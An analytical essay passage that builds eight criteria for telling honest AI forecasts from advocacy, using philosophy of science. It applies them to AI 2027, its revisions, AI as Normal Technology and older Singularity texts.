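Whether speakers benefit from their warnings, and whether they are sincere, affects how much a listener should learn from hearing them but doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. Suppose a listener puts the chance of a serious danger at 10% and thinks a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then not evidence either way, and the listener should stay at 10%. If another speaker is three times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real, hearing it should raise the estimate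 to 25%. A company's interest in a warning can therefore reduce its value as evidence to zero, but the listener would need evidence about the machines to go below 10%.

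## Criteria for telling a forecast from advocacy

Readers can check what a speaker has committed to even when they cannot judge whether the speaker is sincere. Philosophers of science have argued for most of a century about how open to refutation a claim must be to count as scientific. They have never agreed on a rule, but their proposals help in judging forecasts.

### Popper, Lakatos and Laudan

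Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the sun would bend starlight by a definite amount, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have shown he was wrong. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. If one man pushes a child into the water and another jumps in to save it, Adler could say that both needed to prove their courage, so neither act could refute his theory.

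The claim that "machines will be superintelligent some day" is not scientific by this test, because no number of years without such a machine would refute it. Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 does qualify. Probabilities are harder to test, since neither extinction nor survival would refute a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction. Popper knew that no set of results strictly refutes a probability, and he suggested that scientists agree to treat very unlikely results as refutations. This works for a thousand throws of a die, but not for an event that can happen only once, such as extinction.

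In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper also argued against long-range historical forecasts, because history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. The argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, so it seems to apply to superintelligence, which would depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. But the chip industry predicted for decades that engineers would find some way to shrink transistors, without knowing which way. Popper's argument is therefore stronger against detailed stories about life after a Singularity than against a forecast of when a machine will reach a given test score.

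The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists were right not to drop a good theory after one bad result. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, in which people protect a few core beliefs by adjusting secondary ones. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if they only explained away failures. He thought people could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme but should not deny its poor record.

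This suits forecasters better because they revise their views constantly. But correct predictions about chips or test scores may not test the core belief about a superintelligence's goals.

Larry Laudan concluded in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983) that no single line separates science from pseudoscience. Popper's rule that scientific claims must be testable admits the claim that the Earth is flat. In 1982 an American judge ruled that creationism was not science, partly because it could not be tested. Laudan objected that creationists had made testable claims, for example about the age of the Earth, and that the tests had gone against them. He advised people to ask how good the evidence for a claim is instead of whether to call it science. That is good advice for a dispute over "science or hype", but all the evidence about an unprecedented event is indirect, so two people who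 follow it can still disagree about how much evidence there is.

Climate scientists face a similar difficulty because they cannot rerun the century. They make conditional projections of how much warming would follow from a given amount of emissions, and later check them using the emissions that actually occurred. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the later temperatures, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other influences on the climate.

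Astronomers publish revisions to their forecasts. In February 2025 they put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, and within a week new observations had brought it close to zero. Few people called this a false alarm, because the method was public and the estimated chance of impact usually rises and then falls as astronomers narrow down an orbit. AI forecasters can copy the conditional projections and public revisions, but they have no equivalent of the physics used to predict orbits.

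### Eight criteria and how to fake them

These working criteria borrow from all three philosophers and from the practice of those two fields.

1. The forecaster defines the event clearly enough for opponents to agree on whether it has happened. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to spell out what would count before disputing the date. A forecaster can fake this by choosing an event that is easy to check but beside the point, such as an exam score.

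2. The forecast has a date or a probability, because without one it can never fail. The fake is a prominent date that the forecaster does not quite believe. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, the years before it 5% in total, and each later year less than 15%. Then 2027 is the likeliest single year, but there is an 80% chance that the event comes later or never.

3. Readers can check the reasons one at a time, so that a mistake in one place does not stay hidden behind the conclusion. Long lists of references can imitate this if they all lead back to the same few people.

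4. The author says what would change their mind. Naming an observation that nobody could make until it was too late satisfies the wording but not the purpose.

5. The author keeps a dated record of updates. Good forecasters change their minds, but readers should not be able to guess the direction in advance. Someone who has moved a date earlier five times in a row probably should have moved it further the first time. Changing the milestone along with the date makes such a pattern hard to see.

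6. The author reports misses as openly as hits. The State of AI Report, an annual review, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Even an honest list can flatter its author if most of the predictions were easy.

7. Outsiders do the scoring, because authors tend to be generous to themselves, as Kurzweil was. An author can still choose friendly outsiders, or outsiders who copy the author's grades.

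8. The author keeps the forecast apart from any appeal for money or action, so that a reader can accept one and reject the other. A disclaimer is the cheapest imitation. An author can write that a text recommends nothing and then tell a story that leaves the reader with only one sensible choice.

A forecast that meets all eight may still be wrong. The criteria measure how easily other people could find that out.

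### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until they reach superintelligence in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. The team complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and filled the story with figures that readers could check. The story has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and a more hopeful one in which people slow down.

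Ten months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published a first set of grades for their forecast in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on one coding test to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the expected rise. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

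The 65% depends on the method of averaging. The individual predictions averaged 75%, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, which made their forecast look worse. They also admitted an error in a graph they had shared. METR's time horizon for coding was growing at 0.66 times the speed shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the speed their model had implied for a 2027 scenario.

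Another weak result, for how much AI was speeding up research, is harder to interpret. One of the forecasters explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts that the figure was so low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025. A pace calculated from the old starting point therefore reflects both slow progress and the error in the original estimate.

By August 2026 the estimate of the overall pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed further misses. China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the story described, and the survey they used to measure public attention to AI had shown no rise.

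The date in the title of *AI 2027* caused the most confusion. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, not the median estimate. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The group, which Kokotajlo founded, conceded that it had not reported these medians very prominently, and in November 2025 it added a note to *AI 2027*. Some newspapers later reported that the authors had abandoned a confident prediction, though they had never made one.

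The same record shows that Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by January 2026. Both men then moved their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI system good enough that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

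METR's report on Anthropic in November caused a bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to calculate that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They reported the miss and concluded that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", good enough for a company to do without human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027.

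This record is unusually open, but readers may struggle to follow it. The main milestone has changed from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher. In August the forecasters also stated that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which only some of them had assumed before. If governments slow AI down, a late arrival will no longer count as a miss. Climate scientists use the same kind of condition, but they can measure emissions, while there is no agreed way to measure how much a policy has delayed AI.

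The November revision also relies heavily on METR's estimate, which outsiders largely cannot check. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known alternative to *AI 2027* is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute happened to publish two weeks later. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people need time to turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them. They also made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They said they were describing the median outcome and had not tried to put probabilities on it.

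Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, added figures on how slowly people were adopting AI. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. When *AI 2027* asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be pretty much like 2025.

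They also called their thesis "almost tautological" for people who share their picture of how technology spreads, which makes it hard to refute. They denied that an AI breakthrough should count against it, because the thesis concerns AI's effects, not its abilities. This position is consistent, but it excludes most of the evidence that appears from month to month.

In a note, they gave their main exception: they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning that it repeatedly improved itself. In the main text, however, they argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because obstacles outside the technology would remain. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, moved the exception into the argument itself, saying that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.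 That concession is fair, but it needs a threshold, because without one a speed-up of 1.7 times might be the beginning of the exception or well short of it.

### Five texts compared

The table applies the criteria to these two texts and three older ones: Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues, and Nordmann's 2008 essay. Later scorecards and revisions count towards the grade. A text with no checkable forecast of its own fails the criteria on updates, misses and outside scoring, because exempting it would reward vagueness.

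| Criterion | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and colleagues | Nordmann | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Date or probability | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Reasons open to separate checks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| What would change the author's mind | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Recorded updates | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
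| Misses reported | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Scoring by outsiders | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Kept apart from the appeal | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor defines the Turing test and provides for outside judges, but the Singularity has neither a definition nor judges. He published his data and formula, so his reasons are easy to check. He has been less clear about what evidence would make him give up the theory rather than just pay the bet. His scorecard and Armstrong's both concern an earlier book, so they earn him only partial credit. He also mixed his economic forecast with a sales pitch.

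Yudkowsky and colleagues gave no date or probability for human-level AI. They wrote that nobody could be very confident that it would arrive in the next few decades, or rule it out, but that the stakes justified preparing for it. They gave their reasons separately, with references, although Bostrom wrote three of the six works they recommended for further reading and Yudkowsky wrote another. They put their request for co-authors and visiting fellows near the end, under its own heading, so a reader can accept the argument without joining the project.

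Nordmann's essay does no better than theirs. Its subheading called the story of the Singularity "wrong", which is itself a claim about the future, whereas a critic who only calls a forecast unproven does not need to offer one. Anyone can check his example of brain-computer links, but the 2020 date came from his opponents, and he did not say how fast he expected progress to be. Readers can easily verify his figure for child mortality, but not his comparison of his own life with his grandmother's. He complained of "sloppy reasoning" in the same sentence as he made his charge of irresponsibility, which makes it hard to separate the prediction from the moral appeal.

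Kokotajlo and colleagues do best, partly because they published their timeline model. For *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a physicist who writes as titotal read about 300 lines of its code and found serious problems, but credited the team with being open to criticism. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 that summer, partly because of corrections to the model. The team gets only partial credit for saying what would change their minds, because the measures they listed in February 2026, such as research speed-ups and company revenue, bear on when superintelligence would arrive and not on whether it would be dangerous.

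Outside scoring is also only a partial check. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* publishes its rules, the evidence on each side and what would change each verdict. But its maintainer uses the authors' own grades as one reference point, so the two sets of grades could share mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor did much better than Nordmann because they offered two testable predictions and measured how people use AI. They also admitted they were wrong to dismiss people's sense of unusually rapid adoption as mostly a cognitive bias. The guide does not grade the two predictions, and the word "meaningfully" leaves room for argument about what would refute them. They could easily fix that by naming a forecasting contest and a margin.

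As a group, the believers in the table are not more scientific than the sceptics. The two texts from 2025 meet more of the criteria than the two shortest older ones, whichever side they take. Kokotajlo and colleagues have made it easiest for others to show that their forecast is wrong, if it is wrong. This is a good reason to read the forecast, but only weak evidence that it is correct.

### Honest forecasts that are also appeals

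Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for accuracy, though they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were calling it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the most advanced development, a few lines after giving their new dates. They had hurried to publish for this reason, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

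The appeal does not make the forecast dishonest, since someone who sincerely expects a disaster would normally ask people to prevent it. A reader can test whether the forecast depends on the appeal by removing the appeal and checking whether the reasons for the date still hold. In the November post they do, because the calculations do not depend on whether a pause is wise.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, who had helped with the project, suggested a stricter standard: a forecast should be persuasive only if its claims are true. This person thought *AI 2027* came close to meeting it. The aim is excellent, but stories can persuade in ways that work just as well for false claims. Alexander rewrote the material in an engaging style, and vivid details can make an outcome seem more likely even though they make it less likely. In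 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those who read about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave it a higher probability than those who read about a break alone, although the combination cannot be more likely.

Lifland accepted this trade-off in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He said vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine. If a scenario contains twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12%. A detailed scenario can still be useful, as long as the forecasters give separate probabilities for the few claims they most want people to act on.

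A long record of accurate details may also lend too much support to the appeal. In a 2021 post, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted chip export controls, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander said that the post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander was Kokotajlo's colleague by then, so Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the technical predictions as "eerily accurate" carries more weight. But they added that the predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction, and that Kokotajlo had conceded this. His record is therefore good evidence about what AI will be able to do, but much weaker evidence about how people will respond to it.

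Narayanan and Kapoor's text is harder to separate into forecast and advocacy. They wrote that "AI is normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription. They expect people to stay in control of AI partly because they expect institutions to insist on it, which they also recommend. If institutions ignore this advice and people lose control, it will be hard to say whether the prediction was wrong or failed only because the advice was ignored. They could avoid this problem by giving separate forecasts for whether or not institutions follow their advice.

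### Who gets to define the future

Carrico complained that futurists turn political questions into technical ones, and he could make the same complaint about these criteria. They favor people who have the time to build models and keep scorecards, and they let those people choose which events to track. Lifland and Kokotajlo planned to watch research speed-ups, time horizons, company revenue and market value. Nurses or warehouse workers might have chosen staffing, wages and who has the power to refuse a new system. A forecast could meet all eight criteria and still present the plans of a few companies as everyone's future.

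The *AI 2027* team faulted Narayanan and Kapoor for giving no concrete scenario for 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such scenarios make sense only within the team's worldview, because people and institutions can still bring about radically different futures.

Declining to give dates does not avoid the problem, however, because the word "normal" also suggests what to expect and how much to worry. Narayanan and Kapoor said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have made clear that they opposed the belief that AI is exceptional. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell admired their phrase as a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase". The education writer Audrey Watters also treated it as a rhetorical move, and rejected it in a talk to educators, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that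 even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it does not follow that AI resembles past technologies. People who disagree this much about the right comparison will also disagree about which events matter.

Forecasters can meet part of Carrico's objection by letting the people a technology affects choose some of the questions, and by giving separate forecasts for different policies. A single date makes the future look settled, so a forecast could give one date if a law passes and another if it fails, to show what a vote might change. Neither step answers the rest of the objection, which is about authority, because a company does not gain authority by correctly predicting when it will build a superintelligence.
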